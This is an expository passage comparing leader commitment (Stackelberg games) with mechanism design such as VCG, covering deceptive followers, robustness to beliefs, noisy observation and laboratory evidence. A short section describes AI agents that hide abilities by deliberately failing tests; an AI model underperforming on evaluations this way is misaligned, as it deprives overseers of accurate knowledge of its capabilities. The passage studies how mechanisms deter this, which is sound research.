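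A leader who can simulate her followers does not need to know their payoffs. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) train a leader against a model of how followers adapt to each policy she might choose. In one test, a simulated shopping platform chose which sellers to display without observing their costs. Its learned rules raised average consumer surplus, the buyers' gain from trade, by 8.4% compared with the best fixed price cap. The leader still needs to know how the followers learn.

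### Followers who mislead

All of these methods assume that the follower's responses reflect his true preferences. Letchford and colleagues justify this by assuming that the leader either meets a new follower in every round or faces one who cares only about the current round. A follower who expects to meet the leader again may gain by misleading her.

In the matrix game, suppose he plays Right only when she is certain to play Bottom, and Left otherwise. She concludes that any chance of Top will make him switch to Left. Mixtures that include Top then seem to earn her at most 2, so she commits to Bottom and gets 3 instead of 3.5. His payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. The pretence lowers his payoff while she is learning. If she tries playing Top a quarter of the time, for example, he gets 0.25 from Left instead of 0.75 from Right, but he makes up for that loss in a single later round.

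Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how far such deception can go. The follower can lead her to any mixture *x* and response *j* that satisfy

$$u_L(x,j)\ \ge\ \max_{y}\min_{\ell}u_L(y,\ell),$$

and to no others. The right side is the payoff she could secure if he always responded in the way that was worst for her. In the matrix game it is 2. This limit resembles the one in Germeier's theorem, with the roles reversed. By sticking to a false pattern of responses, the follower in effect commits himself to a rule, and the leader's choice of mixture becomes a response to it.

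Birmpas and colleagues show that a leader can't protect herself from a deceptive follower by checking whether his responses are consistent with some set of payoffs. The follower can compute, in polynomial time, false payoffs that would produce the outcome he wants, and then behave exactly as someone with those payoffs would. He can also avoid relying on her to break a tie in his favor if he accepts a payoff that is lower by an arbitrarily small amount.

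The leader can defend herself by planning for the follower to lie. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol only one of two conservation areas, while a poacher chooses which to attack. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
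|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger's best plan is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A then gets 0 from either area, and she averages 0.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking area 1. Against type B, her best plan is to split her time evenly, and she averages 0. But if type A behaves like type B, she splits her time evenly against him too. He attacks area 1 and averages 1, and she gets 0 whichever type she faces.

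The ranger solves this by committing to a menu of patrol strategies. She will patrol area 1 three quarters of the time against a poacher who behaves like type A, and slightly more than half the time against one who behaves like type B. Because she patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, a real type B attacks area 2. To pass for type B, type A would also have to attack area 2, where success is worth little to him, so he prefers to behave honestly. The ranger's average payoff is almost 0.25, compared with 0 from the best single mixture.

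The ranger's menu makes honesty worthwhile, so she is now designing an incentive-compatible mechanism. Gan and colleagues prove that such a menu always exists and that the best one is at least as good for the leader as any single mixture. Finding the best menu is NP-hard, and approximating it is as hard as approximating the best single mixture. But the problem becomes tractable if the leader may also randomise over the entries in her menu. She still needs a prior and a list of the possible types.

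Deception doesn't always hurt the leader. In the prisoners' dilemma, a follower could pretend to gain as much from friendliness as from aggression when the leader is friendly. A leader who believed this would commit to being friendly, and the follower would have to be friendly too to keep up the pretence. Both would then get 30 instead of 20. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives another example, in which the follower's manipulation happens to correct part of a bias in the leader's estimates.

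### What VCG requires

The collector in a VCG mechanism doesn't have to predict anyone's payoffs or guard against this kind of pretence. He also doesn't need a prior, because truth-telling is optimal "whatever anyone believes" (*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, 2026).

Carl's uncertain value is therefore no obstacle. Under the version of VCG in which no neighbour loses, the bridge goes ahead whether his value is 15 or 10. The contribution needed from outside the group is 35 if his value is 15 and 25 if it is 10, but nobody has to know how likely each value is.

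The collector does have to know which decisions are possible and what they cost. He also has to know that payoffs are linear in money, meaning that paying 10 more makes a person worse off by 10, however much they have already paid. This fails if someone runs out of cash. A bidder might value a painting at 80 but have only 40 to spend. If she bids 80 and the highest rival bid is 50, she wins at a price she can't pay, so she can no longer safely bid her value.

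Each agent must also know its own value without needing the others' information. This fails if only Ben, a builder, knows whether the riverbank is stable, because Anna then can't say what the bridge is worth to her until she hears from him.

Finally, someone has to find the decision with the highest total reported value. This is easy for one bridge but harder in an auction of 30 different items. An item's value to a bidder may depend on which others the bidder wins, and there are more than a billion possible combinations. Settling for a roughly optimal decision can undermine honesty as well as efficiency, because an agent may gain by a lie that steers the search to a better decision.

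### What a prior adds, and what it risks

With a prior, the designer can do things that VCG can't. The expected-externality mechanism keeps all the money in the group, and a seller can choose the reserve price that maximises her revenue. But these gains depend on the prior being right.

Suppose the seller thinks two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and sets a reserve of 1/2. If the values actually range only from 0 to 0.6, she sells the painting less than a third of the time. Her expected revenue is about 0.15, compared with 0.2 without a reserve. The bidders still have reason to be honest, because her mistake affects only the reserve. In a Bayesian mechanism, however, the agents may have reason to be honest only if they share the designer's beliefs about one another.

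The economist Robert Wilson made this a general criticism in 1987. Theorists usually assumed that the prior was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, knew that everyone else knew it, and so on. Wilson urged them to keep weakening such assumptions to bring the theory closer to reality. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) treats his call as a foundation of later work on robust design.

A 1988 result by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean shows how much a designer can seem to achieve with a prior. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 40 or 100, with equal probability, and their values match with probability 0.8. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 100 gains 60 if the other's value is 40, which happens with probability 0.2, so the average gain is 12. A bidder with a value of 40 gains nothing.

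The seller now adds a side bet as a condition of entry. Each bidder pays her 16 if the other bidder reports 100 and receives 4 from her if the other reports 40. The bet costs a bidder with a value of 100 an average of

$$0.8\times16-0.2\times4=12,$$

and it costs a bidder with a value of 40 an average of

$$0.2\times16-0.8\times4=0.$$

Bidders can't influence their own bets, so they still report honestly. But the bet takes away everything a high-value bidder expected to gain. The seller's average revenue rises from 64 to 76, which is the average of the higher of the two values. She earns as much as she would have if she had known both values.

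If the chance of a match is really 0.75, a bidder with a value of 40 expects to lose 1 on the bet and stays away. The scheme also works in theory when the correlation is very weak, but the stakes become impractically large. With a 0.51 chance of a match, each bidder would have to pay about 750 in one case and receive about 720 in the other, though the painting is worth at most 100. Without correlation, no bet can separate the two types.

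Few people would accept such terms, and the seller would have to be extremely confident in her probabilities to offer them. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) present a similar scheme in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, but only as a benchmark. They suggest that it might motivate mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of beliefs.

### Rules that work whatever agents believe

In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) responded to Wilson's challenge by expanding an agent's type to include its beliefs about the other agents, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on, as well as how much it values an outcome. They then asked when a designer could achieve a goal under every possible set of beliefs.

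This generally requires ex post incentive compatibility, which means that no agent would regret reporting truthfully after learning the others' types, provided the others also reported truthfully. Bergemann and Morris prove that the two requirements are equivalent if the designer wants one particular outcome, including payments, for each combination of types. When values are private, truthful reporting must then be a dominant strategy, as *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) also notes. So a designer who wants the decision with the highest total value, and who specifies all the payments without trusting a prior, must again use VCG.

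The equivalence can fail if the designer requires only that payments balance and does not otherwise specify them. Different payments may then work for different beliefs, even though no single payment rule works for all beliefs.

Many designers have only partial information. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) studies a designer who has a prior over one part of an agent's type and no probabilities for the rest. She chooses the rules that maximize her expected payoff in the worst case consistent with what she knows.

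*Stable Mechanisms* raises an objection to designing for the worst case. Running a mechanism reveals information that may undermine the reason for choosing it. For example, a seller who knows nothing about bidders' values might begin with no reserve price. After a hundred auctions with honest bids, she would have a good idea of how those values are distributed and would want to set a reserve. A mechanism avoids this objection only if its designer would still choose it after seeing the results.

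### When one agent's information matters to another

Robustness is harder to achieve when values are interdependent. Suppose *n* bidders have each had a painting examined by a different expert, and each cares somewhat about what the other experts found. Bidder *i*'s value is

$$v_i=\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ is what her own expert told her and γ is the weight of each rival's information.

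The seller can ask for the types and give the painting to the bidder who reports the highest one. To keep the winner honest, the seller charges what the painting would have been worth to her if her own type had only just been high enough to win:

$$p_i=\max_{j\ne i}\theta'_j+\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\theta'_j.$$

The primes mark reports. If the others report truthfully, agent $i$'s gain from winning is $\theta_i$ minus the highest rival type. This is positive exactly when her type is the highest, so reporting truthfully is a best response.

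These rules are ex post incentive compatible, and they give the painting to the bidder who values it most as long as γ is below 1. If γ were above 1, good news from a bidder's own expert would raise her rivals' values more than hers. The painting should then go to someone else, and she would have reason to hide the news. The seller needs no prior over the types, but she must know γ to set the price.

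Honesty is only a best response to honesty here. If the others misreport, the price reflects their reports while the bidder's value still depends on their true types. She should then act as if her type were

$$\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}(\theta_j-\theta'_j).$$

Suppose there are three bidders, γ is 0.4, and everyone is sure only that no report is off by more than 10. The two rivals' errors add up to at most 20, so a bidder's best report is within 0.4 × 20 = 8 of the truth. Everyone can work this out, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 6.4, then 5.12, and eventually toward zero. If γ is 0.6, rivals' errors of up to 10 each can make an error of up to 12 the best response, so the reasoning never rules out lies.

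In general the errors shrink only if

$$|\gamma|<\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, derive this limit as the linear case of a general condition they call the contraction property. Below the limit, the direct mechanism, with small adjustments that make the best report unique, achieves full implementation whatever the bidders believe. Between the limit and 1, truthful reporting is still an equilibrium under all beliefs, but under some beliefs there are also untruthful equilibria.

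The limit is one half for three bidders and one tenth for eleven. Changing the mechanism can't raise it, because *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* shows that the contraction property is necessary for robust implementation in any mechanism, including those in which bidders report something other than their types.

### How much the agents have to report

Even if everyone is honest, a designer may be unable to collect enough information. In the footbridge example, each neighbour reports a single number. If the bridge could be any width, each neighbour would have to report a whole curve, with a value for every width, unless the designer already knew the curve's general shape.

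In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) recalls that in some economies with pollution, or with no final date, no decentralised procedure that uses messages of a fixed finite length can guarantee an efficient outcome, even if all participants tell the truth and follow the rules. A designer there has to accept an imperfect result or find some of the information elsewhere.

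### Agents that can hide what they can do

So far an agent could claim to be any type, but evidence sometimes rules out certain lies. Bergemann and colleagues study AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. They prove that the revelation principle still holds as long as the direct mechanism prescribes only actions the reported type can carry out. The rules have to deter an agent from understating its abilities and then disobeying, but they don't need to deter it from overstating them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cites a similar economic model from 1989, in which people could understate their possessions but not exaggerate them.

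### The requirements side by side

The table compares a leader's commitment with VCG and with rules that rely on a prior, such as the expected-externality mechanism. It covers what the designer must know, but not what the participants must know about one another. Some applications also require the designer to know other things, such as how traffic affects delays when setting road tolls.

| What the designer must know | Leader's commitment | VCG | Rules that rely on a prior |
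|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' payoffs | Yes, unless she can learn or simulate their responses | No, agents report them | No, agents report them |
| Prior over types | Yes, to maximise her average payoff when types are uncertain | No | Yes, and agents' beliefs must usually match it |
| Possible outcomes | Yes, including the followers' actions | Yes, with their costs | Yes, with their costs |
| Effect of money on payoffs | Only if she pays or charges the followers | Must be linear | Usually assumed to be linear |
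| Effect of others' information on values | Yes, if it changes their responses | There must be none | Yes, if there is any |
| How to compute the best choice | Easy for one follower of known type, often hard otherwise | Easy for a few options, often hard for combinations | Depends on the goal and the number of types |

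## How rational must the participants be?

A leader's commitment works only if followers see it, believe it and respond with the action that is best for them, while incentive-compatible rules require agents to recognise that honesty is in their interest. Real participants sometimes do none of these things, and the two methods differ in how much damage this causes.

### Seeing the commitment imperfectly

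A security patrol counts as a commitment only because attackers can watch it. Conitzer (2016) points out in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that if they couldn't, a Nash equilibrium would arguably be a better prediction. He also studies cases in which the attacker can observe only some aspects of what the defender does.

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that even a slight chance of error in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested his claim with the following game. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

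| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays Right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Right is a dominant strategy for the leader, and the follower always does best to match her. If they choose at the same time, both play Right and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see her commit to Left, he plays Left too and she gets 4.80.

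Suppose he receives a signal of her action that is wrong 1% of the time. If he is sure that she has committed to Left, he will treat a signal of "Right" as an error and play Left anyway. But then she could switch to Right and get 6.40, so committing to Left is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is for both to play Right, as if she could not lead. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

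Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose the signal is wrong with probability ε, and the leader plays Left with probability 1 − ε. A signal of "Right" is then equally likely to be true or false, because

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon).$$

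The left side is the probability that she plays Left and the signal is wrong, and the right side is the probability that she plays Right and the signal is correct. The follower is therefore indifferent after seeing "Right". If he plays Left with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after seeing "Right", and always plays Left after seeing "Left", the leader is indifferent too, so neither gains by changing strategy. She averages 4.60 if the error rate is 10% and 4.78 if it is 1%, so she keeps nearly all of her advantage.

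Van Damme and Hurkens prove that an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome always exists when the noise is small, and they offer a theory of equilibrium selection that favours it. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to several leaders and followers. For almost all payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game with perfect observation is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

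### Paying to look

A follower may also have to spend time or money to find out what the leader has done. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which two players spend effort to win a prize. For example, the prize might be worth 100 to the leader and 50 to the follower, and each player's chance of winning might equal their share of the total effort.

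If they choose at the same time, the leader spends about 22 and gains 44.4 on average, while the follower spends about 11. If the follower can see the leader spend 50, he can do no better than give up, and she gains 50.

Suppose the follower has to pay a small fee to see the leader's effort. If he is sure that she has spent 50, he has no reason to pay. But if he isn't going to look, she has no reason to spend that much, because he would give up even if she spent less. Morgan and Várdy prove that the players must then behave as if they chose at the same time, however small the fee. Randomising doesn't help the leader here, because for any given expectation of what the follower will do, she has only one best level of effort.

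Morgan and Várdy show that commitment keeps its full value for the leader if the follower can pay a small fee to see her result instead of her effort. In a long-jump competition, the second jumper may know how hard the first will try but not how far she will jump. Chance affects the distance, so it is worth a small fee to find out.

In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy find that small observation costs also remove the leader's advantage in standard models of firms choosing quantities or prices. They get the opposite result when players are less than fully rational. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. A common version gives action *a* the probability

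$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

where *u* is the expected payoff and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. If the leader sometimes makes mistakes, the follower can no longer be certain what she has done, so looking becomes worthwhile.

In von Stackelberg's market, the price is 120 minus the firms' combined output, so a follower who sees the leader produce *x* earns (120 − *x*)²/4. If the leader's output varies around an average the follower knows, seeing it raises his average profit by a quarter of the output's variance. With an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, his average profit rises from 900 to 925, so he would pay any fee below 25 to see the output.

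In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) think that this kind of uncertainty is nearly always present, because followers are rarely sure of a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. They conclude that commitment rarely loses its value in practice. They also distinguish followers who can ignore the leader from those who can't avoid seeing her. In the game of Left and Right, suppose the follower sees the leader's action correctly with a fixed probability and otherwise sees nothing. The leader can then sustain a commitment to Left if that probability is at least one half, even though the follower learns nothing he didn't expect.

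In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy. The contest then has an equilibrium in which the leader randomises and the value of commitment is fully preserved.

### What followers do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play their game for money. The students kept the same role for five rounds and met a new partner in each. When the signal could be wrong, the leader hid a sticker showing her choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong action on the outside. Another 22 participants played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

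| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing Left in first round | Leaders playing Left in last round | Both played Left, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

Bagwell's prediction did well only in the first round with a 10% error rate, when most leaders played Right. With experience, most moved to Left. The followers generally treated the signal as if it were the leader's action. In the noisy games, they answered the signal "Left" with Right only 16 times out of 212, and the leaders learned that they could rely on this. The followers preserved the leader's advantage because they did not reason as Bagwell's argument requires.

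Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report a similar pattern in a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, in which commitment kept its value when it was cheap to observe the leader's move but not when it was expensive.

Some followers saw the commitment clearly and still refused to respond as the leader intended. Without noise, followers answered Left with Right about 10% of the time, which cost them 1.60 and the leader 3.20. Huck and Müller interpret some of these choices as punishing the leader for taking the larger share. Committing to Left is still worthwhile for the leader as long as more than half of the followers go along with it.

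Mistakes are more costly when the leader commits to a finely balanced mixture. In Conitzer and Sandholm's matrix game, her best mixture against a perfectly rational follower is Top half the time, which leaves him indifferent and gives her 3.5. Suppose instead that he follows the quantal response formula with λ equal to 5. He then makes the wrong choice less than 1% of the time when it would cost him 1, but 27% of the time when it would cost him only 0.2. If the leader plays Top with probability *p*, her average payoff is

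$$1+p+\frac{2}{1+e^{-5(1-2p)}}.$$

If she plays Top half the time, she gets only 2.5, less than the 2.99 she would get by always playing Bottom. She does best to play Top about 21% of the time, which gives her 3.11. A leader who expects mistakes should therefore give the follower a clear reason to choose the action she wants.

### What different rules ask of the agents

Participants need relatively little rationality when the rules give them a dominant strategy. Under VCG, Anna only has to recognise that honesty is her best choice, and she doesn't have to assume that Ben and Carl are rational.

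In a Bayesian equilibrium, an agent also needs the right beliefs about the others. In the two-bidder auction where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40 if she thinks her rival's value could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If she instead thinks it lies between 60 and 100, and still expects him to bid half of it, she should bid 50. The bidders reach the equilibrium reliably only if they share a prior and expect each other to follow the equilibrium strategies.

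Nash implementation does not require the prior, but the agents have to know one another's types or learn through repeated play how the others will behave. In Maskin's energy example, Alice chooses Top in state 1 only because she expects Bob to choose Left. She can predict his choice if she knows how he ranks the energy sources and trusts him to act on that ranking.

Multi-stage schemes, in which agents move in turn, can achieve some goals that fail Maskin's monotonicity condition. But *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations* (Philippe Aghion and co-authors, 2012) showed that they are also more fragile. The paper studies schemes like the following contract.

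A buyer and a seller want the price of a good to equal its value to the buyer, which will turn out to be either 14 or 10. Both will know the value, but no court will. They agree that the buyer will announce the value and pay that amount. If he announces 10, the seller may challenge him. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both payments. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9 to an outsider, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

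If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer loses 1 by buying it and 2 by refusing, so he buys. The seller then gets 15 instead of 10. She would therefore challenge a lie, so the buyer does better to tell the truth and break even. If the good is worth 10, he loses 5 by buying it and 4 by refusing, so he refuses. The seller would lose by challenging him, so she lets the honest announcement stand.

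Now suppose each of them observes the value correctly only 99% of the time, and the prior probability that the good is worth 14 is 0.4. If the buyer always announces what he observed, the seller will infer from an announcement of 10 that he observed 10. Even if she observed 14, the two observations cancel out, leaving an expected value of 11.6. If she challenged him, he would expect to lose 3.4 by buying the good and 3.2 by refusing it, so she expects him to refuse and doesn't challenge him. A buyer who observed 14 can therefore announce 10 and gain nearly 4, so always reporting honestly is no longer an equilibrium.

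Making the observations more accurate doesn't solve this problem, as long as some chance of error remains. Aghion and co-authors prove that if any multi-stage scheme achieves a goal that fails monotonicity, some arbitrarily small doubts about the agents' information give the scheme an equilibrium with undesirable outcomes.

### Missing a dominant strategy

Even a dominant strategy helps only if people recognise it. In 1987 Kagel, Harstad and Levin compared the sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending one in which a clock raised the price. In theory, prices should have been the same, but they were significantly higher in the sealed auction, according to EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*.

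Kagel and Levin (1993) measured the mistakes in *Independent Private Value Auctions*. They gave each participant a random value between $0 and $28.30 in every round. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67% of bids were more than five cents above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it, and 6% were lower. Only 2 of the 21 participants had settled on bidding exactly their value by the end.

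Bidders learn little from experience because overbidding is usually harmless. A bidder who overbids loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between her value and her own bid. In Kagel and Levin's auctions with five bidders, winners lost money about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a winner could believe that bidding high had helped her win at no extra cost.

The damage also depends on how much the errors vary. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examines Kagel and Levin's data and finds that the auctions became more efficient over time. Participants overbid as often as before, but by more similar amounts. If everyone adds the same amount to their value, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but pays more.

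People also misreport when choosing schools and jobs. Many school systems, and the programme that assigns new US doctors to hospitals, use versions of a procedure called deferred acceptance. Applicants rank the places they want. Each school or hospital provisionally accepts its best applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next place on their lists. A school or hospital can drop someone it has provisionally accepted if a better applicant arrives, so applicants rejected by their first choice are at no disadvantage at their second. In the standard version, ranking places honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants.

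In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar task, with money at stake, just after they had taken part in the real match. In the task, 23% misreported their preferences. In a laboratory study of school choice by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez (2006), between half and three quarters of participants ranked schools truthfully under deferred acceptance. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that applicants to psychology programmes in Israel often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding. The funding came with no conditions, so these rankings are hard to explain as honest preferences.

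### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains why some dominant strategies are easier to recognise than others. To check that a strategy is dominant, an agent has to compare it with each alternative case by case, for everything the others might do. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. Li applies this test at each point where the two strategies first call for different actions. If *I* is such a point, *S* the strategy and *S′* the alternative, the condition is

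$$\min_{s_{-i}}u_i(S,s_{-i}\mid I)\ \ge\ \max_{s_{-i}}u_i(S',s_{-i}\mid I),$$

where $s_{-i}$ covers everything the others might do that is consistent with reaching *I*. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $10 and is deciding whether to bid $10 or $11 in a sealed second-price auction. If she bids $11, she might win at a price of $3 and gain $7. If she bids $10, she might lose and gain nothing. The best outcome from bidding $11 is better than the worst outcome from bidding $10, so the sealed auction fails the test. To see that $10 is the right bid, she has to realise that whenever a bid of $11 would win at a price of $3, a bid of $10 would too.

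In an ascending auction, she only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. At $8, quitting gives her nothing, while staying with a plan to quit at $10 gives her nothing at worst. Once the price reaches $10, staying can't gain her anything and may lose her money. The right choice therefore passes the test at every price.

Li compared the two auctions in an experiment with 144 students, who played in groups of four. He measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The two should be equal if everyone plays the dominant strategy. In the first five rounds, the average gap was $8.04 in the sealed auction and $3.19 in the ascending one. In the next five, it was $4.99 and $1.77. The winner's expected profit was about $4, so the errors in the sealed auction were large. The ascending format also did better in unfamiliar versions that added a random amount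 to the price.

The same students then chose among four cash prizes in an order of priority. Some ranked all four prizes and a computer then assigned them, while others waited for their turn and picked from what was left. Honest play leads to the same result in both versions, but the actual result differed from it in 36% of games with rankings and 7% of games with turns. Li repeated the test with 404 people, a single round and stakes twelve times as high, and found error rates of 40% and 8%.

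The auction results don't show that obvious dominance itself improves bidding, because bidders in Li's ascending auction also watched a clock and saw how many rivals remained. Experimenters in Berlin separated these features by having people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock play them out. This accounted for about half of the improvement over an ordinary sealed auction, although the dominant strategy was still not obvious in Li's sense. Letting people bid live added only 12%, which was not statistically significant, and showing them how many rivals remained accounted for the rest.

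Obvious strategy-proofness also limits what a designer can achieve. Li shows that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry out top trading cycles, a standard method for exchanging goods such as houses, among three or more people. The neighbours could make their choices obvious by fixing payments of 50, 30 and 10 in advance and building the footbridge only if all three agree. Anna's worst outcome from agreeing is no bridge and no payment, which is also her best outcome from refusing. But if the bridge were worth only 8 to Carl, he would refuse, and the bridge would not be built even though it would be worth 103 to the group and cost 90.

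Li proves that obvious strategy-proofness also requires less trust in the person running the mechanism. Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly the results that a planner can achieve by making a separate commitment to each agent, covering only what that agent can observe. In an ascending auction, for example, a bidder can see that she should quit when the price passes her value, even if she doesn't know whether the other bidders are real.

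### Designing for limited reasoning

A designer can sometimes make rules easier to understand without changing them. A menu description, for example, begins with the options that the other agents' reports leave open to a participant, then explains that she will get the one she ranked highest. For a second-price auction, it might read: "The highest bid from anyone else sets your price. You buy if your bid is above it." This makes clear that her own bid can't change the price. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas worked out such descriptions for matching procedures. In a later experiment with deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski and other colleagues found that a menu description helped participants understand why honesty was best, but had little effect on their average behaviour.

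A designer can also write rules for people who reason only a few steps ahead. In a level-*k* model, a level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is a best response at every level above zero. In other mechanisms, whether honesty is a best response depends on the level-0 habit.

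In the auction where two bidders report values between 0 and 100, the auctioneer halves each report to get a bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If a level-1 bidder thinks her rival reports a number at random, she does best to report honestly, and so do bidders at every higher level. But if she thinks he always reports 60, she should report just over 60 whenever her value is higher than 30. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano (2019) found that goals achievable at every level, whatever level-0 agents do, must satisfy conditions only slightly weaker than Bayesian incentive compatibility, so a designer who assumes less sophisticated agents still faces nearly the same constraints.

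If agents can play repeatedly, the designer can choose rules that help them learn to reach equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose a number and, in every round, respond to the other's last choice *y*. If the best response is 60 − 1.5*y*, both choose 24 in equilibrium, but agents who start at 30 move away from it, to 15, then 37.5, then 3.75. If the rules change the best response to 12 + 0.5*y*, the equilibrium is still 24, but agents who start at 30 move towards it, to 27, then 25.5, then 24.75.

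The second game is supermodular, meaning that the more one agent chooses, the more the other gains by raising its own choice. If such a game has only one equilibrium, many simple ways of learning lead to it. Yan Chen and Robert Gazzale tested this in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (2004), using a mechanism for dealing with harm that one agent's activity causes another. One parameter determined whether the game was supermodular. Play converged significantly better at or just below the threshold for supermodularity than far below it, but raising the parameter well above the threshold brought no significant further improvement.

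### The designer's own reasoning

The designer may also be unable to find the best choice, since both the best commitment to several followers and the most efficient division of many items can be too hard to compute. A VCG designer can keep honesty dominant by fixing a short list of possible decisions before seeing any reports, provided the mechanism finds the best decision on that list and bases its prices on the same list. An agent's payoff still rises and falls with the total value of the chosen decision, so it has no reason to lie, but the list may leave out the best possible decision.

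A leader can likewise consider only a few possible commitments, but a mistake about how the followers reason can still make her choose the wrong one. In a VCG mechanism, the agents' own mistakes can lead to a bad decision.

The table compares what each approach asks of the participants.

| Approach | What participants must know or believe | What they must work out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
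| Leader's commitment | What the leader has committed to, and that she will keep to it | A best response, which with several followers also depends on the others | They don't look, make mistakes or punish the leader |
| Obviously dominant strategy, as in an ascending auction | Their own value and the choices in front of them | Whether the worst result of one choice is at least as good as the best result of another | Few errors in experiments, but the designer can achieve fewer goals |
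| Dominant strategy, as in a sealed second-price auction or VCG | Their own value and the rules | Which choice is best in each possible case | They overbid or misreport their preferences |
| Bayesian equilibrium | A shared prior, and that others will play the equilibrium | Which choice is best on average | Wrong beliefs lead to wrong choices |
| Nash implementation | One another's types, or how others behave from repeated play | A best response to the others' choices | They fail to reach an equilibrium |
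| Multi-stage scheme | One another's types, as common knowledge | What everyone would do at later stages | Small doubts can create bad equilibria |

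## What can rules not achieve, and can a committed leader do better?

Rules cannot achieve some goals even when every participant is perfectly rational. The three main limits concern choices made without money, payments that must balance, and trade that must be voluntary. A leader who lacks the same information faces the same limits.

### Choosing without money

VCG keeps people honest by charging them, but many groups have to decide without payments. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl vote on where to build the footbridge, and the options are the mill, the church and the ford. The site with the most votes wins, and the mill wins ties. Anna's favourite is the mill, Ben's is the church and Carl's is the ford, so if they vote honestly, they tie and the mill wins. Carl likes the mill least, so he does better to vote for the church, which then wins by two votes to one.

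Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that under every significant voting system that doesn't rely on chance, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite published a similar result in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use people's rankings to pick one of three or more options, and that always pick an option everyone ranks first. If honesty is a dominant strategy under such a rule, whatever people's true rankings are, then one person is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

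*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof. A group is decisive if any option wins whenever all the group's members rank it first. The three neighbours together are decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group, so one person is decisive alone.

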